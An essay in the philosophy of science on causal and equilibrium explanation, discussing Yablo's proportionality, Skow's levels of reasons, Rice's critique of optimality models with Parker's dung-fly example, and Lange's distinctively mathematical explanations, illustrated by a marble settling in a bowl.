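The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon called Sophie, who pecks at red things and nothing else. She pecks at a scarlet target. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo thinks it is better to say that the target's red colour caused her to peck than that its scarlet colour did, since "scarlet" is more specific than it needs to be. This idea, called proportionality, is that a cause should include as much detail as its effect requires and no more.

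Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* makes the idea precise with a test. One candidate cause, x, *screens off* another, y, if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. Suppose someone released our marble 10 cm from the centre of a bowl whose rim is 12 cm from the centre. If they had released it inside the rim but not at 10 cm, it would still have ended up at the bottom. So "inside the rim" screens off "at 10 cm", which is too specific. "Somewhere in the kitchen" is too general, because a marble released in the kitchen but outside the rim would have ended up on the floor.

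The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* gives the usual terms for this relation. Red is a determinable, and scarlet is one of its determinates, or more specific forms. Likewise, being inside the rim is a determinable, and being at 10 cm is one of its determinates. Which description is proportional depends on the outcome we want to explain.

| Outcome | Proportional description of the release |
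|---|---|
| The marble is at the bottom after a minute | Inside the rim |
| It is 0.009 cm from the bottom after 7 seconds | About 10 cm from the bottom, on either side |
| It comes down the right-hand wall | Inside the rim, to the right of the bottom |
| It settles in the right-hand hollow of the two-hollow bowl | To the right of the ridge |

*Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, a survey of the theories, describes a strict view on which causes have to be proportional, so the claim that releasing the marble at 10 cm caused it to end up at the bottom is false. Woodward thinks the claim is true but explains less than the more general one. Other philosophers think it is true but misleading, because mentioning the 10 cm suggests that the figure mattered. The survey finds few defenders of the strict view and says that people wrongly attribute it to Yablo. His paper on mind-body relations does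 make proportionality a condition on causes, but in 1992 he wrote only that we should "normally" prefer the more proportional candidate.

On the strict view, the exact sex ratio in the year 1000 was not a cause of today's ratio, so Fisher did not omit a cause when he left it out. On the weaker views, it may have been a cause, but we explain today's ratio better without the exact figure. Sober's critics need only the weaker views to argue that Fisher was right to omit the population's detailed history.

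Yablo's proportionality test compares only more and less specific versions of the same factor, so it does not help us choose between the slope and the release. It favours "the wall slopes down to the bottom from every side" over a description of the exact curve, and "inside the rim" over "at 10 cm". Neither the slope nor the release screens off the other, because the marble would not have reached the bottom with only one of them.

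Yablo considers a stronger principle, superproportionality, which requires a cause to screen off every other candidate without being screened off by any of them. He rejects it because almost nothing would pass. Our marble was at 3.68 cm after one second, and given that position, its release at 10 cm no longer matters. The position at one second would therefore rule out the release as a cause, a later position would rule out the one at one second, and so on.

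Yablo also estimates how often every candidate would fail. Suppose each candidate is as likely as not to screen off any other. A candidate survives a comparison only if it screens off its rival and its rival doesn't screen it off, which has a probability of 1/4. With n candidates, and treating the comparisons as independent, the probability that all of them fail is

(1 − (1/4)^(n−1))^n

This is 56% for two candidates, 82% for three and 98% for five. A principle that usually leaves an event with no cause is too strict.

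### Are proportional causes too disjunctive?

Preferring general candidates to specific ones creates a problem, because we can make any candidate more general by adding "or". For example, "someone released the marble inside the rim" can become "someone released the marble inside the rim or lowered it to the bottom with tweezers". The marble would still be at the bottom if someone had used the tweezers instead, so the longer statement screens off the release. The release then no longer counts as a cause, even though nobody used tweezers. *Proportionality in Causation* describes the same problem for a rock that breaks a window, where "the rock was thrown or hit the window" displaces the throw.

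To avoid this, we have to limit what counts as a more general version of a cause. Lewis ruled out disjunctive events. Another option in the survey is to keep the object and time the same and let only the property become more general, as red is more general than scarlet. "Released at 10 cm" and "released inside the rim" meet this requirement because they differ only in how precisely they give the marble's position. Lowering the marble with tweezers is neither a more specific nor a more general version of releasing it inside the rim.

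It isn't always obvious which descriptions are disjunctive. In the table, "about 10 cm from the bottom, on either side" picks out two separate places in our slice through the bowl, but in the whole bowl those places belong to a single ring around the bottom. If we paint three hollows of an egg tray red and ask why a marble is in a red hollow, the proportional description of where it started is a list of three regions. But it seems more natural to name the hollow it started over and add that this one is red. Yablo allows for this. The survey quotes him as saying that proportionality should be "traded off against naturalness".

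The objection does show that we can't find causes by mechanically choosing the most general description. But it counts little against "inside the rim", a natural description that covers a single range of positions.

### Skow's two levels of reasons

In his 2017 article on levels of reasons, Skow defends a simple causal theory, on which the reasons why an event occurred are its causes. He calls these first-level reasons. A second-level reason is a reason why something is a first-level reason. For example, suppose Jill throws a rock at a window, Joan sticks out her mitt and catches it, and the window stays intact. Joan's sticking out her mitt is a reason why the window is intact, but only because Jill threw the rock. Jill's throw is therefore a second-level reason, though it is clearly not a reason why the window is intact.

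Skow gives laws of nature the same role as Jill's throw. If someone drops a rock from 1 metre, it hits the ground at about 4.4 metres per second. The height of the drop is a reason why it lands at that speed. The law that relates speed to height, s = √(2dg), where d is the height and g the acceleration due to gravity, is only a reason why the height matters.

Skow reads Fisher the same way. The cause of today's 1:1 sex ratio is that the past ratio was never extreme, a fact he considers better proportioned to the outcome than any exact past ratio. Fisher's conditional statements, that the ratio would be 1:1 today after any non-extreme past ratio, are second-level reasons. They explain why it was enough that neither sex was ever missing.

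But biologists admired Fisher for these conditional statements, so it seems odd to say that the statements don't answer the question. Skow replies that a good response to a question can contain more than its answer. When Sally asks whether Caleb is coming to the party, "He's sick" is a good response because it tells her what she would have asked next, although the only possible answers are yes and no. Similarly, nobody would believe that the ratio is 1:1 because it was never extreme unless they were also told why that would be enough. According to Pincock's (2017) review of Skow's book *Reasons Why*, Skow calls such additions "epistemic enablers" because they help us recognize that a cause is a reason.

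If someone asks why the marble is at the bottom of the bowl, the answer is that it was released inside the rim. The fact that it would have ended up there from anywhere inside the rim is a second-level reason, and a good response would include it too.

### Is the slope like oxygen?

The slope and the friction explain why releasing the marble inside the rim mattered, so they are second-level reasons. They may also be causes. Skow (2017) counts the oxygen in the room both as a reason why striking the match mattered and as a reason why the match lit. The slope seems more like the oxygen than like Jill's throw, because the window would have been intact even without the throw, whereas the marble would not be at the bottom without the slope. The slope therefore also passes Woodward's intervention test. Skow cannot object that a shape is the wrong kind of thing to be a cause, since he says that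 the layout of the bridges in Königsberg caused a walker's failure to cross each of them exactly once.

Skow soon changed his mind about oxygen. In "A Theory of Background Conditions", a chapter of his 2018 book, Skow distinguishes events, in which something does something, from states, in which something is a certain way. He now says that the presence of oxygen is a state and "not a cause of the lighting". It is only a background condition, a reason why striking the match caused it to light. The slope of the wall is also a state, so on this theory it is not a cause.

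The starting position doesn't seem to be a cause either, because "the marble was inside the rim" describes a state. Only someone letting go of the marble was an event. "The ratio was never extreme" also seems to describe a state, which would rule it out as the cause in Fisher's explanation, the role Skow had given it a year earlier. He could cite events instead, such as parents having children, but he would need to describe them without bringing back the detailed history he had rejected as too specific.

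A review of Skow's 2018 book *Causation, Explanation, and the Metaphysics of Aspect* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that the orthodox view allows states to be causes. Skow relies heavily on English grammar, and the reviewer finds it unlikely that English grammar matches the causal structure of the world so neatly.

The marble gives another reason to doubt that the difference between states and events settles what is a cause. If the marble sits at 10 cm on a flat rubber sheet and someone then presses down the middle to form our bowl, the change of shape is an event and the marble's position is a state that was there all along. Once the bowl has formed, its wall pushes the marble inwards exactly as before. By that test, the shape and the release have swapped roles, but only because a different factor changed last, and where the marble settles depends on the same things in both cases.

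Skow's 2018 book does give shapes an explanatory role. It describes a kind of structural explanation that cites a thing's structure to explain why something had certain causes or effects. Skow holds that this is not causal explanation. "The release brought the marble to the bottom because the wall slopes inwards" seems to be an example. This is close to the attractor account, but it explains why the release had this effect, not why the marble is at the bottom.

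### Who shaped the bowl, and which part of it pushed?

Fred Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Suppose someone wires a bomb to a car's ignition, and the driver later turns the key. Turning the key is the triggering cause of the explosion. Wiring the bomb is the structuring cause, because it explains why turning the key sets off the bomb instead of just starting the engine.

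Letting go of the marble is likewise the triggering cause of its journey. The structuring cause is whatever gave the bowl its shape and position, such as a potter making it and someone putting it on the table. The shape itself is the condition that the potter produced, and it determines what effect the release has, but it is neither kind of cause. So even someone who refuses to call a shape a cause can accept that the marble's resting place has causes besides the release.

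Dretske's distinction fits Fisher's case less well. Nobody released the human population at some starting ratio, so its sex ratio has no obvious triggering cause. But it has structuring causes, including whatever led people to avoid mating with their siblings. These are events in the population's history, and unlike the exact ratio in the year 1000, they affect where the equilibrium lies.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's idea of a program explanation offers another way to classify the bowl's shape. A higher-level property "programs" for an effect by ensuring that some cause or other of it is present, much as a computer program ensures that suitable electrical events occur without being one of them. In one of their examples, which *Proportionality in Causation* discusses, Fred's coughing causes a conductor's annoyance, but the fact that *someone* coughed explains the annoyance. In another,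 a sealed flask cracks because the water inside is boiling. Particular molecules break the glass, but the boiling ensures that some molecules or other will.

This describes the bowl well. At each moment, one small patch of wall pushes the marble inwards. A marble released 10 cm to the right meets different patches from one released 10 cm to the left. Because the wall slopes down from every side, there is always some patch that pushes the marble inwards, wherever it is. Sober would be right that the equilibrium explanation doesn't identify which patches pushed the marble, but the explanation would still be causal.

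The robotic arm that stands ready to fetch the marble is a problem here too, because its settings also ensure that something will bring the marble to the bottom, even though the arm never moves. A program explanation therefore has to cover what actually happened, as "someone coughed" covers Fred's coughing. The slope of the wall, unlike the arm's settings, covers the pushes that moved our marble.

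Jackson and Pettit's view also makes it hard to count the patches as causes. A patch of wall pushes the marble only because its molecules repel the marble's. If the slope of the whole wall isn't a cause because the patches do the pushing, then the patches aren't causes either, and we may be left with causes only in fundamental physics. Yablo answers a similar worry about whether beliefs and pains can cause anything when brain states already do. He thinks a general fact can be part of a more specific one and need not compete with it. A pigeon trained to peck at crimson objects pecks at one because it is crimson, but nobody concludes that its redness made no difference. On this view, the slope of the whole wall and the slope of each patch can both be causes.

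### Does Skow win by reclassifying the explanation?

Skow's theory risks being too easy to defend. Whenever a scientist's explanation contains something that isn't a cause, Skow can call it a second-level reason and say it is part of a good response to the why-question but not part of the answer.

Lawler (2019), in *Levels of Reasons Why and Answers to Why Questions*, objects to this step. Skow accuses his opponents of mistaking second-level reasons for first-level ones, but Lawler argues that they may just disagree with Skow about what an answer can contain. If someone asks how you rescued a woman from the water, you might answer that you jumped in, swam five metres, took hold of her and pulled her back to land. Swimming five metres is part of that answer, though it doesn't answer the question by itself. Lawler suggests that to ask why an event happened is to ask what it depends on. The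 speed of the falling rock depends on the law as well as on the height, so a complete answer can include both. Pincock likewise thinks it uncharitable of Skow to accuse Woodward of confusion, because in Woodward's considered view a general regularity is part of what makes something a cause.

Lawler's view fits the marble better. "Because someone released it inside the rim, and the wall slopes down to the bottom from every side" sounds like a single answer rather than an answer with a helpful addition. If so, the slope is part of the answer whether or not we call it a cause.

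Skow's distinction does more than protect his theory, though. The example of the rock and the mitt shows that a fact can explain why a cause mattered without being a cause of the outcome, and this is plausible whatever we think about explanation in general. Skow also strengthens his theory in a way that makes it easier to refute, by requiring that a reason be a cause and that it be a reason *because* it is a cause. A cause that explains an event in some other way would refute this version.

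In his earlier paper on non-causal explanations, Skow took almost the opposite approach. In his example, water on a stove is at 80 degrees Celsius because someone turned the knob halfway. We learn more about why the water is at that temperature if we also know what temperature each other position of the knob would have produced. Skow counted this information as part of a causal explanation. By the same standard, the rule that the marble settles wherever the bottom of the bowl is would count too. *There May Yet Be Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)* objects that this theory is too permissive. Skow now prefers his later approach, which uses a narrower idea of a cause and counts less information as part of the answer.

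The later approach also leaves Fisher's discovery out of the answer. People already knew that the human population had never been all male or all female. Fisher showed why that was enough to produce a 1:1 ratio. Sober could therefore accept Skow's answer and still maintain that Fisher's own contribution cites no causes. But Fisher's conditional statements describe what different past ratios would have led to. Together with the claim that a population with only one sex would have died out, they show how today's ratio depends on the past, which Woodward counts as causal information.

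## Do models that explain a trait as optimal describe its causes?

Fisher's argument belongs to a large family of equilibrium explanations that biologists call optimality models, in which a trait is common because it is the best one available. In *Moving Beyond Causes*, Rice (2013) argues that many of these models explain a trait without accurately describing its causes, and that some explain it better because they don't. Sober objected that an equilibrium explanation leaves out the path a system took, and his critics answered that it still describes the forces at work. Rice goes further than Sober, because he thinks optimality models usually get the forces wrong too.

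### How to build an optimality model

An optimality model starts with a set of options and a quantity to maximize or minimize, which biologists call the currency. The modeller then writes a function that gives the value of the currency for each option. This function represents the constraints and trade-offs. For example, making a bridge wider also makes it heavier and more expensive, so the best bridge is not the widest one.

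Rice's main example is the yellow dung fly. Males gather at fresh cattle dung and compete for the females that come to lay eggs there. Copulation lasts 36 minutes on average, and the biologist Geoff Parker wanted to know why. In his model, the options are different copulation times, and the currency is the number of eggs a male fertilizes per minute.

Females mate with several males, so Parker first had to find out whose sperm fertilizes the eggs. Parker (2021) recalls in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two "Seminal" Publications* that he exposed some males to radiation, which left their sperm able to fertilize eggs but kept those eggs from hatching. By counting the eggs that failed to hatch, he could tell how many each male had fertilized. The last male to mate fertilized over 80% of the remaining eggs on average. His share rose with the length of copulation, but each extra minute added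 less than the one before.

The trade-off is that a male who is copulating can't look for other females. Parker found that males spend an average of 156 minutes per mating on searching for a female and then guarding her while she lays. If a male copulates for c minutes and fertilizes g(c) eggs, his rate over the whole cycle is

R(c) = g(c)/(156 + c)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the rate is highest when

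g′(c) = g(c)/(156 + c)

The left-hand side is the gain from another minute of copulation, and the right-hand side is the male's average gain per minute. He should leave when another minute would gain him no more than that average. *Optimal diving* gives the same rule, the marginal value theorem, for an animal deciding when to leave a patch of food that is running out.

To see how the numbers work, we can use an invented curve of the right shape:

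g(c) = 49(1 − e^(−0.0635c))

The constant 0.0635 gives a best time of 41 minutes, as Parker's own curve predicted. The value 49 makes the male's average about 0.23 eggs per minute, the figure Parker measured in the field.

| Copulation time | Eggs fertilized | Length of cycle | Eggs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 23.0 | 166 min | 8.33 |
| 20 min | 35.2 | 176 min | 12.01 |
| 36 min | 44.0 | 192 min | 13.76 |
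| 41 min | 45.4 | 197 min | 13.82 |
| 60 min | 47.9 | 216 min | 13.31 |
| 100 min | 48.9 | 256 min | 11.46 |

A male who stays for 100 minutes fertilizes the most eggs per female, but he mates too rarely for this to pay.

So far, the model shows only that 41 minutes would be best. Rice points out that this doesn't explain why flies copulate for about that long. To explain that, we need what he calls optimization assumptions, which give us reason to expect the population to reach the optimum. Here, the assumptions are that males with a higher fertilization rate are fitter, that their offspring inherit their copulation time, and that nothing else outweighs natural selection. Given these assumptions, 41 minutes is the equilibrium of the evolving population, and the model becomes an equilibrium explanation.

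### Does a general explanation have to leave out causes?

Rice, like Sober, values equilibrium explanations for showing that a population's particular history hardly mattered. He rejects Strevens's view that such an explanation works by giving a little information about the actual history. If it did, Rice argues, adding more of that history would improve it. This objection isn't quite fair to Strevens, because his procedure removes any detail that makes no difference. But the two do disagree about ecological models that leave out the underlying mechanisms, which Strevens considers partial explanations at best.

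Rice has a better argument when the thing to be explained is a general pattern. Fisher's model can explain why the sex ratio is *often* 1:1 in species that otherwise have little in common. A detailed account of how one species reached that ratio would not fit the others. Rice quotes two biologists who compare this to designing bridges, where the elementary principles are the same for rope, wood, concrete and steel. Keith Dowding makes a related claim about political science in *So Much to Say*. He thinks general accounts that cite background structural conditions are explanatory, although we would not ordinarily call them causal.

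A general explanation has to omit whatever varies between the cases, but what remains can still be a cause. Potochnik gives the example of table salt, which dissolves easily in water. One explanation is that salt contains sodium, an alkali metal, and the atoms of all alkali metals hold their outer electrons loosely. This explanation covers several metals and ignores most of the differences between them, but the loosely bound electrons are still part of what makes salt dissolve.

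### Can a false model identify true causes?

Parker's model makes several assumptions that are false or that nobody has reason to believe. It treats the population as infinite and assumes that offspring inherit their copulation time perfectly. Its options include every possible copulation time, whether or not any fly ever had it. It also assumes that selection pressures never change. Rice concludes that models like this provide "little, if any, accurate information" about causes. We can't just delete the false assumptions, because we need them to derive the result. In a finite population, for example, a trait can become more or less common by chance (drift), so the population may not end up at the optimum.

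How much a false assumption matters depends on the case. Suppose half the males copulate for 41 minutes and half for 36, sons copulate for as long as their fathers did, and males have sons in proportion to the eggs they fertilize. On our invented curve, the 41-minute males fertilize about 0.5% more eggs, so selection raises their share of the population from 50% to about 50.12% in one generation. Chance also changes the share, typically by √(0.25/N) in a population of N males. With a million males, that is 0.05 percentage points, less than half the effect of selection. With a hundred males, it is 5 points, so selection hardly matters.

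The assumption that the population is infinite stands in for a claim that is true of many real populations, that they were large enough for selection to outweigh chance. Population size is a difference-maker, since a tiny population might well have evolved a different copulation time. Similarly, "offspring inherit the trait perfectly" stands in for "offspring resemble their parents closely enough". Both requirements are thresholds, like the requirement that the marble's bowl have enough friction.

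Potochnik's view of idealization is similar. She mentions Rice only once, but she discusses the same kind of model. Many models in evolutionary game theory assume that a strategy spreads in proportion to its success. This is strictly false, because parents pass on genes, not strategies. But the assumption represents the effect of genetic inheritance without describing how inheritance works. She therefore calls explanations based on these models "broadly causal".

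She also sets a limit on what an explanation may leave out. Let E be the event we want to explain, C_expl the causal information in the explanation, and C_k any selection of events from the event's history. She requires that

Pr(E | C_expl) ≈ Pr(E | C_expl and C_k) for every C_k

If an explanation is adequate, learning more of the history should not make the event much more or less likely than the explanation already made it. Her example is a kitchen light that comes on after she flips the switch, goes down to the basement and resets a tripped breaker. "She flipped the switch" usually explains why a light is on. But once we add that the breaker had tripped, the light is very unlikely to be on, so this explanation is inadequate until it includes the reset. Likewise, if a harsh winter had once left only ten male dung flies alive, Parker's model would not be an adequate explanation by itself.

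Rice could object that we have replaced the model with a different one, whose statements are true but too vague to yield 41 minutes. But they yield a figure close to 41, and the fact to be explained is that flies copulate for *about* that long. Rice also says that a population only has to behave "as if" it were optimizing, whatever actually happened along the way. Requiring only this weakens the explanation. If we know only that populations end up at the optimum, we are like someone who knows that marbles always end up at one spot under a cloth, but not why. By Rice's own account, showing that a trait is the best one available doesn't explain why animals have it. Selection supplies the reason, but only if it really took place.

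### Is a trade-off a cause?

Rice would not consider the most important relationships in optimality models causal even if the models were perfectly accurate. Many models include a trade-off between the average energy a population's members take in and their average risk of being eaten. Rice says it would be odd to claim that this trade-off causes anything. It doesn't push, pull or compress anything. The calculation also doesn't describe one event following another. Parker, for example, found the best copulation time by drawing a tangent to a curve.

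The missing events are not a serious problem. The structural equations for the masses on springs contain no events either, but they correctly predict what happens if someone holds one of the masses. The diagram is also only half of the dung fly explanation. The other half is a process in time, in which selection favoured some copulation times over others for many generations.

Rice's more difficult objection is that it is unclear what it would mean to intervene on the main trade-off in Parker's model. The trade-off is that time a fly spends copulating can't be spent on anything else, and Rice says that intervening on it would require changing that principle.

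He is right that nobody can change this principle, but the best copulation time also depends on things that people can change. If searching and guarding took 78 minutes instead of 156, the best time on our curve would fall from 41 minutes to about 33. If they took 312 minutes, it would rise to about 50. An experimenter could keep some populations of flies where females are easy to find and others where they are scarce, and see after many generations whether copulation times had diverged. If they had, the search time would be a cause of the copulation time by Woodward's test. The principle about minutes would then explain why the search time matters, which is the same role that the law has in Skow's example of the falling rock.

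Rice expects this kind of reply. He argues that we can't change one factor alone in real populations, because everything depends on everything else, and that models only make it look possible. This is a fair warning about dung flies. If all males copulated for longer, fewer of them would be searching at any moment, and each would probably find a free female sooner. The 156 minutes are therefore partly a result of the copulation time they are supposed to explain. Making females scarce might also increase the number of males that mate with each one, which would change the fertilization curve. These dependencies make it hard to predict how *much* the copulation time would change, but they aren't a reason to think that search time has no effect.

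Rice proposes keeping Woodward's what-if questions but dropping the requirement that they be about interventions. On this view, an optimality model explains a trait because it shows how the optimum would differ under other constraints and trade-offs, and also which facts about the population don't matter. In a passage Rice quotes, Woodward allows that an explanation may be non-causal if it answers a what-if question that we can't interpret as being about an intervention. Purely mathematical explanations may fit this description, but Parker's model doesn't seem to, because its most useful what-if questions are about how long males search and how quickly they displace a rival's sperm.

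### Who decides which causes to leave out?

Potochnik thinks that what an explanation leaves out reflects the interests of the researchers who gave it. She discusses Harris sparrows, which range from pale to dark within a flock. Dark birds almost always drive pale birds away from food, but they are no stronger and have no more offspring. The puzzle is why one shade hasn't taken over.

John Maynard Smith answered with a model called the Hawk-Dove game. Let V be the value of a piece of food and C the cost of an injury. Two pale birds each get V/2 on average. A dark bird takes all the food from a pale one. Two dark birds fight, and each is as likely to win the food as to suffer the injury, so they average (V − C)/2. If p is the share of dark birds, the average payoffs are

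Dark: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

Pale: (1 − p)V/2

These are equal when p = V/C. If an injury harms a bird more than the food benefits it, p is less than 1 and the flock stays mixed. With invented values of V = 2 and C = 10, 20% of the birds are dark. If the food were worth twice as much, 40% would be.

A biologist who studies development might answer the same question differently. Suppose birds with the same genes can be either pale or dark. This biologist would look for the genes that make colour depend on the surroundings, such as the number of aggressive birds in the flock. The game-theoretic model leaves this out and assumes that colour is heritable. Potochnik argues that both explanations can be good. They describe different parts of the causal history of the same fact, and each is irrelevant to someone whose interests the other serves.

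Rice agrees that our interests determine how much detail we want, but he and Potochnik disagree about what remains when the detail is removed. In the sparrows' case, the share of dark birds in the simplified model depends on the value of food and the harm from injury. Both affect the birds, and changing either should change that share. It seems more natural to call this a causal pattern, as Potochnik does, than a non-causal structure, as Rice does.

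The sparrows also show that selection can explain an equilibrium that isn't the best outcome for the population. If all the birds in a flock were pale, each would average 1. But a single dark bird in that flock would get 2, so dark birds would spread until they made up 20% of the flock, when each bird would average only 0.8.

### Being optimal and being selected for it

A trait can also be the best one available without having evolved for that reason. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin 1979) illustrates this with the dome of St Mark's Cathedral in Venice. The dome rests on rounded arches, with tapering triangular spaces called spandrels between them. Any dome on rounded arches has spandrels, and the artists made good use of these. Each one holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water, and the design fits the narrowing space so well that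 the space might seem to have been made for it.

They make the same point about the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*. A museum label suggested that the legs helped the animal get up from the ground. Perhaps they did, but its ancestors had longer front legs, so this doesn't explain why the legs shrank. They may have shrunk as a side effect of the head and hind legs growing larger. Biologists can test this by comparing how body parts change in proportion to one another.

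Gould and Lewontin mainly complain that biologists rarely consider such alternatives seriously. When a trait falls short of the predicted optimum, they add another trade-off and call the trait the best compromise. We could easily do this with the dung flies. The model predicts 41 minutes and the flies take 36. If we changed the time for searching and guarding from 156 minutes to 103, the model would predict exactly 36. But if we chose 103 only to close the gap, the match would be no evidence that selection shaped the trait.

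Gould and Lewontin describe a case in which reasoning from optimality went wrong. David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the model, and to a lesser extent their own mates, much more the first time. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity when it could still reduce their number of offspring. But the males may just have learned that the model was harmless. Gould and Lewontin suggest the obvious test of showing a male the model for the first time *after* the eggs are laid. When other researchers repeated the work with a related species, the males never attacked their mates at all. The researchers then proposed that replacement mates were scarcer in that species, which kept both results consistent with optimal behaviour.

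Critics of Gould and Lewontin's paper include Queller (1995), who attacked its rhetoric in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*. But the demand for tests that an explanation could fail is hard to dispute, and Parker's work meets it better than Barash's. Parker measured the search time and the fertilization curve and calculated the best copulation time from them. The calculation could have given five minutes or three hours. He now says only that the observed time was "in the general area predicted", but he considers this the first evidence that sexual selection had shaped how males of any species allocate their sperm.

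The match is still weaker evidence than it looks. On our invented curve, a male who copulates for 27 to 64 minutes stays within 5% of the best possible rate, so selection for the exact optimum would be weak. A match in one population also doesn't rule out an unrelated reason for copulating for 36 minutes, such as the time it takes to transfer sperm. Comparing populations with different search times would be a better test, because if the cause were unrelated, we would have no reason to expect copulation times to vary as the model predicts.

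Petter Holme's essay *The eureka fallacy of optimization* (2025) extends the complaint beyond biology. Holme thinks we find optimization explanations unusually satisfying and therefore accept them too easily. One of his examples is Zipf's law, the pattern in which the second most common word in a text appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. George Zipf thought this happened because people use language efficiently, and Benoit Mandelbrot turned the idea into a mathematical model. Herbert Simon then derived similar distributions from a model of random growth, in which nobody is trying to be efficient and words that have already appeared often are more likely to appear again. Holme thinks there is some truth in both explanations, since common words do tend to be short, but he thinks this tendency is too weak to explain how accurately the law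 holds.

Holme also describes agreeing to mentor a young academic at another university. He was asked when he didn't feel too busy, and it seemed like the kind of thing he does. He wasn't after favours, a better CV or a reputation. Explaining his choice by a norm that evolved to keep people's commitments in balance would replace a decision made in seconds with a process that took years, and many similar stories are equally plausible. Holme writes that anyone who explains something as optimization has "to show that optimization is happening" and not merely assume it.

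The answer to this question about evidence affects what an optimality model can explain. Suppose that the flies' copulation time is a by-product of how fast they transfer sperm. Parker's calculation that 41 minutes is the best time would still be correct. If females had been harder to find, the best time would have been longer, but the flies would still have copulated for 36 minutes. Search time would therefore make no difference to how long the flies copulate.

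## Can mathematics or structure alone explain where a system settles?

Parker's calculation of the best copulation time is mathematics, so it would be correct even if selection had never acted on the flies. This suggests a stronger case for the attractor account than Sober's. Sober argued from the fact that an equilibrium explanation leaves out the path to the outcome. A defender could argue instead that the explanation shows the outcome had to occur, given the system's structure. If mathematics makes the outcome necessary, the forces seem to have no part in explaining it.

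*What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (Lange 2013) defends explanations of this kind. Its simplest example is a mother who fails to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 isn't divisible by 3. No change in the forces of nature would help her, whereas weaker gravity would help someone who had failed to lift a heavy box.

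Lange accepts that the number of strawberries is a cause of the mother's failure to divide them evenly. With 24 she would have succeeded, so the number passes Woodward's test. Skow likewise counts the layout of Königsberg's bridges as a cause. Lange still considers the strawberry explanation non-causal, because the number explains her failure by making success mathematically impossible, not by being a cause.

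He also denies that leaving out causal detail makes an explanation non-causal. We can explain why a square peg won't fit a round hole without describing the forces between molecules, and he counts that explanation as causal. His view therefore doesn't support Sober's argument from the missing path.

### Why a double pendulum has at least four equilibria

A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the weight, or bob, of another. Let α be the angle between the upper rod and the vertical, and β the angle between the lower rod and the vertical. An equilibrium configuration is a pair of angles at which both bobs stay at rest if nothing disturbs them. Lange gives two explanations of why there are at least four such configurations.

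The causal explanation starts from gravity. If the upper bob has mass m and hangs on a rod of length L, and the lower bob has mass M and hangs on a rod of length K, the pendulum's potential energy is

U = −(m + M)gL cos α − MgK cos β

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The bobs can rest where the slope of U is zero in both angles, which requires sin α = 0 and sin β = 0. Each rod must therefore point straight down or straight up, giving four configurations. Only the one with both rods down is stable.

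Gravity is not part of the mathematical explanation. Each rod can turn through a full circle, so the upper rod's possible positions form a circle, and for each of these the lower rod's positions form another. The pairs of angles therefore form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. If we bend this surface until the height of each point equals the pendulum's energy in that configuration, the equilibria are the points where the surface is level: the bottoms of pits, the tops of peaks, and saddles, which are shaped like mountain passes.

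The surface is finite and has no edge, so it has a lowest point and a highest point. For any surface with one hole, a theorem relates the numbers of level points:

pits − saddles + peaks = 0

With at least one pit and one peak, there must be at least two saddles, which makes at least four level points. On a doughnut standing upright like a wheel, the pit is at the bottom, the peak is at the top, and the saddles are at the bottom and top of the hole.

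Attaching springs can move the equilibria, but the configurations still form a torus. Lange therefore thinks that only the mathematical explanation shows why two very different double pendulums *both* have at least four equilibria. If we calculated each pendulum's equilibria from its own forces, the match would look like a coincidence.

The explanation does use a law of nature, because it follows from Newton's second law that a bob at rest stays at rest only if the net force on it is zero. Lange replies that this law would still have held if gravity had weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. He regards it as part of a framework that any force must obey, rather than a description of particular forces. Juha Saatsi, quoted in *Not so distinctively mathematical explanations* (Jha, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), objects that the law is already causal information. The law is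 abstract, but so is the fact we want to explain.

Jha and colleagues also find a gap in the mathematics. The theorem covers only ordinary pits, peaks and saddles, and some energy functions have level points of other kinds. For example, suppose that springs and gears gave a double pendulum the energy

U = sin α + sin β + sin(α + β)

This surface is level in only three places: a peak where both angles are 60°, a pit where both are −60°, and an unusual saddle with three ways down where both are 180°. Jha and colleagues mention that a distorted torus can have just three level points, but leave open whether any real pendulum has such an energy. If one does, whether a double pendulum has four equilibria depends on the forces after all. Jha and colleagues conclude that Lange's explanation is really a causal one.

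This conclusion seems too strong. Mathematicians have proved that every smooth energy function on a torus has at least *three* level points, so Lange could explain why there are at least three without mentioning the particular forces.

The greater difficulty for the attractor account is that he explains how many equilibria the pendulum has, not where it settles. His pendulum has negligible friction, so it keeps swinging if released away from equilibrium, and none of its equilibria is an attractor. A real pendulum would end up hanging straight down, but the theorem doesn't distinguish that configuration from the other equilibria.

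### Every bowl has a lowest point

A similar argument applies to the marble. Any continuous surface (one without gaps or jumps) has a lowest point if it lies over a region that is bounded (finite in size) and closed (it includes its own edge). Both conditions on the region matter, because a slope that goes down forever has no lowest point, and neither does one that goes down towards an edge we have left out. If the whole rim is higher than some point inside it, the lowest point is inside too. If the surface is also smooth, it is level there, so a marble could rest there.

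This is the most general version of the attractor account, because the theorem holds for salad bowls, valleys and egg trays, whatever the strength of gravity. But it leaves out most of what we wanted to explain.

The theorem doesn't determine where the lowest point is. It still holds if we move the bowl 2 cm to the right, so it can't explain why the marble is here and not 2 cm away.

Nor does it follow that the marble goes to the lowest point. Suppose we tilt the bowl with two hollows slightly, so that its height in suitable units is

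h(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + 0.1x

In thick syrup, the marble moves downhill at a speed proportional to the slope, so dx/dt = x − x³ − 0.1. The left hollow is now at −1.05 cm, with a height of −0.35, and the right hollow is at 0.95 cm, with a height of −0.15. A marble released at 2 cm settles in the right hollow, although the left one is lower.

The theorem also doesn't explain why anything moves downhill. If we fill a bowl with water and let go of a wooden ball at the bottom, the ball floats up. The bowl has the same lowest point, but the forces on the ball are different. To explain why the marble settles at the bottom, we have to cite gravity, which pulls it down the slope, and friction, which stops it. Both are particular forces, so by Lange's own standard this explanation is causal.

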